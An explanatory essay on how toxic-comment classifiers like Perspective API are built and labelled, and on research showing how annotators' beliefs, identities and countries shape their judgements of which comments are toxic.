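# Whose values a toxic-comment classifier encodes

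## How is a toxicity classifier made, and who takes part?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores comments for how rude, hateful or disruptive they are. News sites, forums and social networks use them because people post far more than moderators can read; English Wikipedia's discussion pages alone had gathered about 63 million comments by 2015. The first automatic filters used lists of banned words. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) point out in *Like trainer, like bot?* that such lists are hard to maintain, since language and norms shift and users find ways round them. Newer classifiers learn from thousands of comments that people have labelled, using an algorithm that finds which patterns of wording go with which label.

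The best known of these classifiers is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a small unit of Google. An API lets one program send requests to another. In this case, a website sends Perspective a comment and gets a number back. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. Because this definition depends on how readers react, people have to supply those reactions.

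### One comment's path

In an invented example, one Wikipedia editor writes to another on an article's talk page, where editors argue about its content: "Did you even read the source before deleting my paragraph? Embarrassing."

A classifier's builders, meaning the data scientists and their organisation, decide which comments to collect and therefore which ones can reach an annotator. In *Ex Machina*, a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), of the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, found that only about 1 percent of comments in a random sample contained an attack, which gave an algorithm little to learn from. They therefore added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block. About 17 percent of these added comments contained an attack.

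Annotators then label comments for the classifier to learn from. *Ex Machina* used workers on CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker first took a ten-question test, and anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70 percent was removed, which excluded roughly the worst 2 percent. The builders wrote the test, so they had already decided the right answers for those comments. An annotator who gets the sentence about the paragraph sees only that sentence, without the article, the deleted text, or any earlier insult that might have provoked it.

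Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic and four do not. The builders need a rule for turning these ten answers into a target label, the single answer that the classifier will learn to reproduce. Under a majority vote, the label is "toxic" and does not reflect the four dissenting answers. The builders can instead use the share of annotators who called the comment toxic, here 0.6. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both and found that models trained on shares were better even at predicting the majority's answer. For their best design, the chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless comment rose from 95.9 to 96.6 percent. Majority voting has still remained common.

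Then the builders train the model. The best models in *Ex Machina* broke each comment into short runs of characters, which probably helps with misspelt insults, and an algorithm adjusted the weight of each run until the outputs came close to the target labels. To judge the result, Wulczyn and colleagues again used crowd workers, collecting 20 labels for each of 8,000 comments. They measured how well the model predicted the pooled view of ten annotators, and it did better than the pooled view of three others.

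Later, a newspaper reader types nearly the same sentence under an article. The newspaper's software sends it to the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1, say 0.6. Jigsaw explains a score of 0.8 as 8 in 10 people finding the comment toxic, according to documentation that a user quotes in a GitHub discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They argue that the scores do not measure how many people would agree, because Jigsaw normalised them against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix unlike that of any real comment section.

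The platform then sets a threshold to turn the score into a decision. Coral, a commenting system for news publishers, uses a default of 0.8, according to *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, the documentation for its link to Perspective. Above that threshold, the software warns the author and rejects the comment. Our reader's comment, which scored 0.6, would pass at the default setting but not on a site with a threshold of 0.5.

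Other arrangements leave more of the decision to people. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), which draws on interviews with people on the project, describes several. The Spanish newspaper El País alerts commenters before they post. A tool that Jigsaw developed with the New York Times groups comments by score so that human moderators can review them in batches. A browser extension called Tune lets readers use a dial to choose how much toxicity they see. Jigsaw advised against leaving the decision to the software because, as its research group Conversation AI put it, "the models make too many errors".

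### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a comment that the classifier flags although its target label is harmless, and a false negative is one that it passes although its target label is toxic. Wulczyn and colleagues set their threshold where the two kinds of error balance, and a reader can work out from their figures what a moderator would see.

Out of 100,000 ordinary talk-page comments, about 900 contain a personal attack, as judged by a majority of annotators. The classifier also flags about 900 comments, but only 63 percent of its flags are correct. It therefore catches 567 attacks, misses 333, and wrongly flags 333 harmless comments. These false positives are a third of one percent of all harmless comments but more than a third of all flagged comments, so a platform that quotes only the first figure will make the classifier's flags look more reliable than they are.

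A higher threshold leaves up more harmless comments but also more attacks. No calculation can determine the right threshold. Binns and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether people leave a given discussion because of overzealous removal or because they see comments that offend them, which can differ between groups of users.

### Who has a say

Builders, annotators and the platform all act on the comment before anyone sees the outcome. That outcome affects the comment's author, its other readers and the person it is about, but nobody in the process above asks them what they think, and the annotators answer in their place. Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, call crowd annotators a proxy for the users of the finished system.

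Wulczyn and colleagues, who built the Wikipedia data, raised the still open question of how good a proxy annotators are. They wrote that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of the Wikipedia community. They also asked who defines the truth for a property like this one, and how much a classifier would change if they had asked different people.

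Labels can come from professional moderators as well as crowd workers. Rieder and Skop report that the New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million comments, dating back to 2007, along with its moderators' decisions on them. Jigsaw used these to build a second family of models, including one that estimates how likely a Times moderator would be to reject a comment. Other news outlets then used that model, applying the Times' standard on sites whose readers had never seen it.

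### The Wikipedia toxicity dataset

The same Wikipedia project produced a second set of labels, for toxicity, and much of the research on whose judgement a classifier reproduces relies on it. Cambo and Gergle count 159,686 talk-page comments and 1,598,289 individual labels, about ten for each comment. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, about 5,000 crowd workers took part. The dataset includes the age group, gender and education of 3,591 of them, and whether English was their first language. It also gives every annotator an identifying number, so researchers can see who gave which label, whereas many datasets include only the combined result.

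The instruction was "Rate the toxicity of this comment", with five possible answers on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Answer | What the comment is like | Its effect on you |
|---|---|---|
| Very toxic (−2) | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful | Very likely to make you leave a discussion |
| Toxic (−1) | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable | Somewhat likely to make you leave |
| Neither (0) | | |
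| Healthy contribution (+1) | Reasonable, civil or polite | Somewhat likely to make you want to continue |
| Very healthy contribution (+2) | Very polite, thoughtful or helpful | Very likely to make you want to continue |

The word "you" meant that annotators had to say how they themselves would react. A crowd worker with no stake in a Wikipedia article may react quite differently from an editor who has spent months on it.

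In the 2017 count by Binns and colleagues, 28.6 percent of the workers were female, 55.6 percent were male, and 15.8 percent chose "other" or did not report a gender. Cambo and Gergle found that the average comment had labels from 5.57 men and 2.97 women. Nearly every comment had at least one woman's label, but men could usually outvote women when they disagreed. Eighty-five percent of annotators were between 18 and 45.

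Beyond Wikipedia, Jigsaw used the dataset in building models for Perspective and as the basis of a public competition on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to build the most accurate model. Researchers still train and test new algorithms on it.

### How far the annotators agreed

Ten labels for one comment are easier to trust if they tend to match. A common measure of this is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011) sets out in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*. The formula is

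α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed among annotators who labelled the same comment, and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the same labels had fallen on the comments at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

A small example shows why the correction for chance is needed. Two annotators label four comments. Both call the first toxic and the second and third harmless, but they disagree on the fourth, so Dₒ is 1/4, or 0.25. Three of their eight labels are "toxic" and five are "harmless". Of the 28 possible pairs of labels, 15 differ, so Dₑ is 15/28, or about 0.54. Alpha is 1 − 0.25/(15/28), or about 0.53.

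If both annotators call the first comment harmless too, they still agree on three comments out of four, but only one of the eight labels is "toxic". Seven of the 28 pairs of labels differ, so Dₑ falls to 0.25 and alpha drops to 0. Two people who call almost everything harmless will agree most of the time by chance, and alpha corrects for that.

For the Wikipedia toxicity data, Cambo and Gergle report an alpha of 0.45. They compare this with Krippendorff's advice that it is customary to require at least 0.80, and that 0.667 is the lowest limit for tentative conclusions. Wulczyn and colleagues had published the same 0.45 for the personal-attack labels, so Cambo and Gergle's figure may have come from that dataset instead. Even if it did, alpha on the toxicity labels is still far below the standard, since Binns and colleagues computed it separately by gender and got 0.468 among women and 0.494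 among men.

Wulczyn and colleagues called an alpha of 0.45 in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour, and a blogger, Rob (2017), judged it good agreement for a task of this kind. These comparisons show that the Wikipedia annotators were no worse than others, but they do not make the annotators' combined label more certain. Careless work, a vague question and a real difference of opinion can all produce the same alpha, so it cannot be used to identify why the annotators disagreed.

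### Perspective API and what comes after it

Perspective grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw's researchers and women who had been targets of Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. Rieder and Skop trace the project's purpose to that meeting: abuse silences people, so moderation could widen a conversation as well as restrict it. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?*, it was then trained on millions of comments from the New York Times, Wikipedia and unnamed partners, rated by panels of ten people.

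Use of Perspective grew quickly. In February 2021, Jigsaw announced that it was handling 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw 2021). Hartmann and colleagues treat this as the peak, but a later Jigsaw retrospective, *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, puts use at almost two billion a day, with more than 1,000 partners and 18 languages. According to the same retrospective, The New York Times tripled the number of articles open to comments.

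Researchers also adopted Perspective, often as a measuring tool. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, and 50 used it to measure toxicity in online debate. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots, and 29 used it to filter the text those models are trained on. The remaining 18 were critiques. A standard based on crowd workers' ratings of comments had thus spread into political research and the development of other AI systems, despite flaws in its definition and labelling scheme.

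The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons: advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind, and Jigsaw's mission has moved on to other problems. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration.

Perspective's users have several alternatives. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, is a classifier that anyone can download and run. Its makers trained it on the data from Jigsaw's three Kaggle competitions, so Jigsaw's idea of toxicity remains in use without Perspective. OpenAI runs a free moderation endpoint, a service much like Perspective, with thirteen fixed categories and a model that the company can change without changing its name. Other language models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written policy along with the comment. Some forum operators use a general-purpose chatbot model. An administrator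 who asked what to do after Perspective's closure was advised to do this on the support forum of Discourse, a maker of forum software.

With a written policy, a site can state its own rules without first collecting a hundred thousand labels. Hartmann and colleagues observe that this also lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition. The newspaper reader who remarked on the deleted paragraph may have no more say than before.

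Stakeholder misalignment is a gap between the standard a classifier applies and the standards of the people who build it, label data for it, use it or are judged by it. Cambo and Gergle trace it to the long series of choices that go into a classifier, and they call the model's resulting position among these people model positionality. The error rates that builders usually publish can miss this gap entirely, because they measure mistakes against the annotators' combined label. A classifier could match that label on every comment and still be wrong by the standards of the people in the conversation.

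## How differently do people judge the same comment?

A builder's choice of annotators matters mainly if their disagreements follow a pattern, because a different panel would then label the same comments differently. If annotators disagreed at random, any large panel would produce much the same target labels. Researchers have found many patterns linked to people's beliefs, identities, experiences and countries, most of them modest in size.

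In an American survey reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and all five chose the same point for only 15 percent of the comments. One tweet called someone "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two people rated it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic at all.

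Kumar and colleagues deliberately sampled contentious comments, so everyday disagreement is lower than this. In a pilot, people agreed about 90 percent of the time on comments that Perspective API scored below 0.1, but only 65 percent of the time on those scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The team therefore took more comments from the middle and upper-middle of the range. A platform's choice of threshold also matters most for these comments.

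People who agree that a comment is toxic may still disagree about why. Participants could mark a comment as an insult, a threat, profanity, sexual harassment or an attack on someone's identity. When all five raters found a comment toxic, they picked identical categories only 0.4 percent of the time. The wording of the question also matters. In another pilot, about a tenth of the people who explained how they recognise a "toxic" comment mentioned unconstructive or off-topic remarks, but nobody mentioned them for "hateful". Results from studies that ask about toxicity, offensiveness and racism are therefore not directly interchangeable.

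### Beliefs about race and the kind of post

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues varied the kind of post as well as the kind of person judging it. They recruited 641 American crowd workers, using a preliminary survey to find more Black and conservative participants than crowdsourcing sites usually provide. Even so, the sample was 85 percent white and 59 percent liberal.

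Everyone rated the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, including one with the question "Where is white history month?" Five were in African American English (AAE), a family of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. The last five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. No post fell into more than one category, so a reaction to swearing could not be mistaken for a reaction to dialect.

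Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions about their own beliefs. Sap and colleagues measured racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale, a questionnaire from the 1980s. The table gives correlations between people's answers and their ratings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means people who scored higher on the belief tended to give lower ratings. "None" means no statistically significant correlation.

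| Participant's belief | Anti-Black posts: how racist? | AAE posts: how racist? | Vulgar posts: how offensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | None |
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | None | None |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | None | None |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | None | 0.25 |
| There is one correct English | −0.17 | None | 0.11 |

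Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. Scores on the racist-beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts, and politics accounts for about a fifth. For the AAE posts, the scale accounts for less than 1 percent.

Gender and race mattered less than beliefs. Women rated the anti-Black posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 60 percent of the time. Black participants found these posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5), but did not rate them as significantly more racist.

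Sap and colleagues also predicted that white annotators would rate the AAE posts as more toxic than Black annotators would, but they found no significant difference in offensiveness ratings (d = 0.14). They suggest this may be because Black Americans vary in how they regard AAE and many people who are not Black now use it online. The sample may also have been too small to detect a difference. With only about 83 Black participants, the result is still compatible with a true gap of 0.3.

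Conservatives gave anti-Black posts lower toxicity ratings than liberals did, but they gave swearing higher ones. Because these differences run in opposite directions, comparing how strict the two groups are overall could miss both.

A second study more closely resembled an ordinary annotation job. It had 173 annotators and 571 posts, each rated by six people: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Again, people who scored higher on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the gap in racism ratings was larger for posts with a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed for use among themselves. But these AAE posts could also contain swearing, which conservatives objected to more in the first study, so part of their apparent reaction to dialect may be due to vulgarity.

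### Prejudice or politics?

The meaning of the strongest correlation in the first study depends on what the Modern Racism Scale measures. Its items include the claims that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States and that minorities are "getting too demanding in their push for equal rights". A conservative might agree with these because of views about government or the economy, without feeling hostile to anyone. In the sample, scores on the scale had a correlation of 0.70 with conservative politics, so the scale could be measuring little more than conservatism.

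The published correlations allow a rough check. A partial correlation estimates how closely two things go together among people who are alike in a third. For the scale and the racism ratings of anti-Black posts, with politics held constant, it is

(−0.574 + 0.703 × 0.441) / √((1 − 0.703²)(1 − 0.441²)) ≈ −0.41

Holding politics constant weakens the correlation between the scale and the ratings from −0.57 to −0.41. Holding the scale constant nearly removes the correlation between politics and the ratings, which weakens from −0.44 to about −0.06. The scale therefore captures something that a single liberal-to-conservative score does not.

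The correlation need not reflect prejudice. Some of the anti-Black posts express opinions much like those in the scale. One begins "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal", which is close to the scale's item about discrimination. Anyone who agrees with that item is unlikely to call the post racist, so the correlation partly comes from asking people for the same opinion twice. The second study eases this worry a little, because it took 113 anti-Black posts from an existing hate-speech dataset and still found a link. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that other scales might have given other results.

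Conservatives might also give lower ratings because they value free speech. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this in *Illusory interparty disagreement*. They asked 3,357 Americans, chosen to match the population on traits such as age, race and party, to imagine running a social media platform. Each participant read four descriptions of potentially objectionable posts and decided whether to remove the posts or suspend the account. The posts varied in their target (Black, Jewish, Palestinian or white people), their author and their severity, which ranged from criticism to incitement.

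Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on priorities. Both were more likely to act against anti-Black and antisemitic posts than against anti-white ones, and both acted more often as the language became more severe. The political party of a post's author did not affect either group's decisions. The main difference was that Democrats prioritized posts against Palestinians over posts against white people, while Republicans did not.

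Democrats were typically 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to act against a post, whatever its target, including posts against white people. Republicans did not put anti-white posts first, as they should have if their reluctance to remove posts came mainly from loyalty to white Americans. Solomon and colleagues conclude that Republicans' preference for free speech looks fairly principled.

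They also concede that people can use a principle to cover for prejudice. Earlier research by White and Crandall found that more prejudiced people were more likely to defend free speech when the speech concerned race, but not otherwise. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, people who valued free speech more gave anti-Black posts lower ratings for racism. This raises a similar doubt, because a belief in free speech is a reason to leave a racist post up, but not to find it less racist.

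Participants did not realize how much they agreed. Solomon and colleagues also asked them to guess what a typical Republican and a typical Democrat would do. Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove anti-Black posts and overestimated how often they would remove anti-white ones. Republicans underestimated Democrats' willingness to act against anti-white and antisemitic posts. Public argument about moderation can make the parties seem further apart than they are.

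*Illusory interparty disagreement* is good evidence that Americans share priorities, but it doesn't show how far they agree about particular comments. Participants read descriptions that already stated whom the posts targeted and how severe they were, whereas annotators labelling posts for a classifier have to work that out from the post itself. Two people can agree that anti-Black hate speech should be removed and still disagree about whether a remark about white history month is an example of it.

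### Harassment, religion and sexuality

Kumar and colleagues asked participants about their lives as well as the comments. They estimated how each trait changes the odds that someone rates a random comment as at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For a person who would otherwise have a 30 percent chance of calling a comment toxic, the last column below shows how each trait changes that chance.

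| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | 30 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44 percent |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41 percent |
| Target of toxic content in the past | Never a target | 1.48 | 39 percent |
| Advanced degree | High school only | 1.37 | 37 percent |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36 percent |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 35 percent |
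| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33 percent |
| Witness to toxic content in the past | Never a witness | 0.78 | 25 percent |

People who have been targets of abuse tend to rate comments as more toxic, while those who have only seen it tend to rate them as less toxic. Kumar and colleagues speculate that past targets sympathise with the person being attacked, and that witnesses may compare each new comment with worse ones or have become used to abuse. Participants answered the questions about harassment after rating the comments, so an unpleasant set of comments might have affected what they remembered.

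Religious and LGBTQ+ participants both flagged more comments, but they may not have flagged the same ones. An odds ratio for a random comment measures only how readily people call things toxic, so it cannot distinguish a person who objects to blasphemy from one who objects to jokes about gay men. Religious participants were especially likely to label comments as profanity or threats, and the largest increase for LGBTQ+ participants was for threats.

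The same limitation may explain why the larger survey seems to conflict with *Annotators with Attitudes*. In the survey, conservatives and liberals were equally likely to call a comment toxic, as one would expect if conservatives are more lenient about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing, and the survey mixes both. Men and women did not differ significantly either.

### When the comment is about the annotator's own group

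Differences between groups might show up more clearly in comments about those groups. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested this at Google and Jigsaw in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. They set up three pools of American annotators: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. All three labelled the same 25,500 comments from news sites. A third were sampled from comments that mentioned African Americans, a third from comments that mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third from comments that mentioned neither. Each pool gave every comment five labels.

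Overall, the pools were almost equally strict. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's, so a comment with a 30 percent chance of being called toxic by an LGBTQ rater would have about a 29 percent chance with a control rater. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly. Gaps were larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times the LGBTQ pool's and 0.71 times the African American pool's. For insults, the African American pool was slightly more lenient than the control pool.

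The pools disagreed about individual comments more than these totals show. The African American pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12 percent of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did so about as often. The control pool was stricter on some of these comments and more lenient on others, so the differences largely cancelled out in the totals. Seventy-one percent of the comments with gaps this large mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the averages matched.

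Chance accounts for some of these gaps. An average of five labels is unstable, so even two pools of similar people would differ by a point on some comments. They might do so more often on comments about identity, if those are harder to judge. Comparing two control pools would show how much of the 12 percent is noise. On the other hand, recruitment probably made the pools more alike than the groups they came from, because everyone was between 18 and 35 and had scored at least 75 percent on a screening test whose correct answers the researchers had set.

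*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the group a post was about (the in-group) and three non-members (the out-group) rated each of 6,822 posts. The in-group and out-group verdicts differed on 27.5 percent of the posts.

The direction of disagreement depended on which group the post was about. For posts about Asian people, out-group annotators more often missed harm that in-group annotators saw. For posts about Black people, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and women, out-group annotators more often saw harm where in-group annotators saw none. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were more evenly balanced. Hiring stricter or more lenient annotators would therefore not bring the labels closer to the views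 of every group.

*ModelCitizens* seems to contradict the earlier studies about LGBTQ+ people. Kumar and colleagues found LGBTQ+ participants more likely than others to call a comment toxic, and Goyal and colleagues found them very slightly more likely, but in *ModelCitizens* out-group annotators were stricter. The question put to annotators may explain the difference. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted, so out-group annotators had to guess how other people would feel. When the group often faces abuse, someone guessing on its behalf may prefer to call a post toxic if in doubt.

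The posts also differed in that they came from a collection that a language model had written. For 4,302 of them, another model supplied the surrounding conversation. Generating posts makes it easy to cover every group, but people may react to them differently than to posts by real users. Adding the conversation reduced disagreement between in-group and out-group annotators for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other groups.

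### Countries and moral values

All the studies discussed so far used Americans, but crowd workers and internet users live all over the world. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected judgements from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 comments from a set of 4,554, all taken from Jigsaw's toxicity datasets. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language and half used their own. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about six moral values, including care (not harming others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation).

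The main analysis of regional differences is in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, by Davani, Díaz and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The widest gap, 0.39 points, is only about 0.3 standard deviations, similar to the gap between men and women on anti-Black posts. Giving people a definition narrowed the regional differences but did not remove them.

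Countries within a region sometimes differed more than the regions themselves did. Averages were above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina and below 0.6 in China. The Chinese average may reflect the sample as much as the country, since two-thirds of the participants there were between 30 and 50, a larger share than in any other country. The study was also entirely in English, so the participants in countries such as Egypt and China were fluent English readers judging comments that English speakers wrote mostly for one another.

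As in the American studies, disagreement depended on the type of comment. Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a social group, even though the researchers had chosen half of the dataset because earlier annotators had disagreed about it. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes. Most annotators in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, while most in the other four regions did not, so the split was not simply between Western and other countries.

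Moral values explained some of the variation. People who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher, and those who scored one point above it on purity gave ratings 0.05 points higher. The country's average on either value had no significant effect. A one-point difference in care shifts a rating by less than half the gap between the Arab countries and Oceania, so these figures support a narrower claim than Davani and colleagues' conclusion that moral values shape perceptions of offensiveness far more than geography does.

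Geography matters far less than differences between individuals. In the statistical model, individual differences accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for countries and 0.7 percent for regions. Care and purity are only part of that 39.5 percent, which also includes anything else that makes one person rate consistently higher than another, even a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale.

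Grouping people by values did not produce much agreement either. D3CODE divided participants into six clusters with similar moral outlooks and measured agreement within each, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. Agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and agreement between people in a region and people outside it was only slightly lower, at 0.09 to 0.11. The contentious comments in the dataset lower all these scores, whether people are compared with others inside their region or outside it.

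### How well does identity predict a person's judgement?

Even when two groups differ on average, the difference may be a poor guide to how any one member judges a comment. Assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. For example, white annotators might be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, even if a particular white annotator is not.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested how much knowing annotators' demographic groups helps predict their individual labels. Using 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 people from the Kumar survey, they trained a model with a separate component for each annotator. In a second version, they added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. In a third, they assigned people to these groups at random.

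The real groups helped the models no more than the random ones did. On a measure where 100 is perfect, the models scored 62.2 for women without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The differences were not statistically significant for any group.

This was a demanding test of demographics, because the model had already learned from each person's own labels. If it has been trained on Maria's labels for 15 comments, adding that she is a woman may not improve its predictions, even if gender would have helped predict a stranger's labels. A harder question is whether demographics help with people the model has never seen.

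Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, used a language model, Llama 3, to predict how individual annotators would label text. Their data had 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, who rated offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. For annotators who also appeared in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding an identifying number for each person improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics gave no meaningful gain over the text alone.

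The improvement appears to have come from the model using demographics to recognise individual annotators. It came mainly from people with an unusual combination of traits, such as the only annotator of a certain age, race, gender and education. Because their demographic profile was enough to identify them, the model learned how each of them labels but little about how similar people do.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) asked which traits of annotators and comments go with higher ratings. They reanalysed four public datasets, including the Kumar survey and D3CODE. Their statistical method gives each annotator and comment its own baseline rating and shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero. They then counted the effects that were still clearly different from zero.

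Demographics on their own were poor predictors of how people judged comments. In one dataset on hate speech and another on offensiveness, no annotator trait remained a predictor by itself, although earlier researchers had reported demographic differences in the offensiveness data. When Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE annotators into two random halves, how much a person valued care was the only trait that remained a predictor by itself in both. In each of three samples from the Kumar survey, two attitudes remained predictors: whether the person was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed.

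Those two attitudes are weak explanations, because wanting a comment removed is close to calling it toxic. Still, the link suggests that asking people about the specific comment is more informative than asking who they are. The method is also deliberately strict, so it could miss a small demographic effect.

Demographics explained ratings better when combined with particular words or with each other. In one dataset, hateful words raised ratings more among older annotators than among younger ones. In another, older people gave lower ratings than younger people among strong conservatives but higher ratings among strong liberals, so neither age nor politics alone would have shown much effect. In D3CODE, there were signs that women gave higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. But when D3CODE's annotators were split in half, only about half of the surviving effects appeared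 in both groups, so any single combination needs confirmation before a builder relies on it.

Across these studies, more of the disagreement was within groups than between them. The Wikipedia data fit this pattern, since Binns and colleagues found that women agreed only moderately with other women, and men with other men. Knowing that someone is a gay man or an Egyptian is therefore not enough to safely infer what they will think of a comment, and a single annotator cannot represent a group.

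The make-up of a panel matters even when group membership only weakly predicts individual judgments, because majority voting turns a small difference between groups into a large difference in target labels. Suppose that 45 percent of one group and 55 percent of another would call a certain comment toxic. Guessing a person's answer from their group would be right only 55 percent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. But if a builder hires ten annotators from the first group, a majority of at least six will call the comment toxic about 26 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for ten annotators from the second group.

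## Is disagreement about toxicity a matter of error or of values?

When builders take a majority vote, they treat the outvoted annotators as mistaken, and sometimes they are. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) mention an image dataset in which a kayak is labelled "dolphin", and no difference in values could make that label right. Toxicity labels are seldom so plainly wrong. An annotator may disagree with the majority because she pressed the wrong button, the question was unclear, she lacked context, or she has a different standard of acceptable behaviour. A builder can correct a slip, reword a question and supply missing context, but a difference in standards will remain.

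### Why annotators split

In *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of close votes. They had data science students label Wikipedia comments from a Jigsaw competition, then examined 60 that three students had called toxic and two had not. In 46 of these, they thought it was open to interpretation whether the comment was an insult or an incitement to hatred or violence. One such comment told another editor that "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous", which some readers will take as an attack on the editor and others as criticism of the edits.

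Seven of the 60 comments were definitely toxic, and on these a majority vote would have overruled a mistaken minority. It would have given the wrong target label to another four, which were definitely not toxic. The researchers made these judgements themselves. They had left out the most severe comments, so clear cases are probably more common outside this sample.

Annotators can also disagree because they are using different definitions of toxicity. Pachinger and colleagues counted only insults and incitement as toxic, while Jigsaw's definition is broader. They checked 50 comments that were labeled toxic in Jigsaw's data but not in their own. Eight of these, including accusations of lying, looked toxic only under a broader definition.

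An open-ended question can produce different answers that are all correct. In *ToxiREX* (2026), Schouten, Markov and Vossen asked annotators for the main negative implication of Reddit comments. One comment, about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, discussed claims that God was punishing the country and accused President Erdoğan of abandoning secularism. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, while the others recorded bad behaviour by Erdoğan or his government. The annotators accepted one another's answers as equally right.

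The annotators reviewed 47 English comments with everyone's answers in view. Before the review, they had given identical answers for 34 to 82 percent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, they agreed on at least 72 percent for every question. They had all already judged these comments toxic, so the exercise concerns what a comment means more than whether it is acceptable.

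Annotators who lack context can miss an insult or see toxicity where there is none. *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (Sheth, Shalin and Kursuncu, 2021) gives the example of telling a teenager that she dresses like her grandmother, which is hurtful but contains no offensive word. The word "jihad" can alarm a reader who does not know that it also means a spiritual struggle. In a survey cited in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), more than half of crowd workers wanted more context for confusing tasks, and over two-thirds thought it would help to know what the labels were for.

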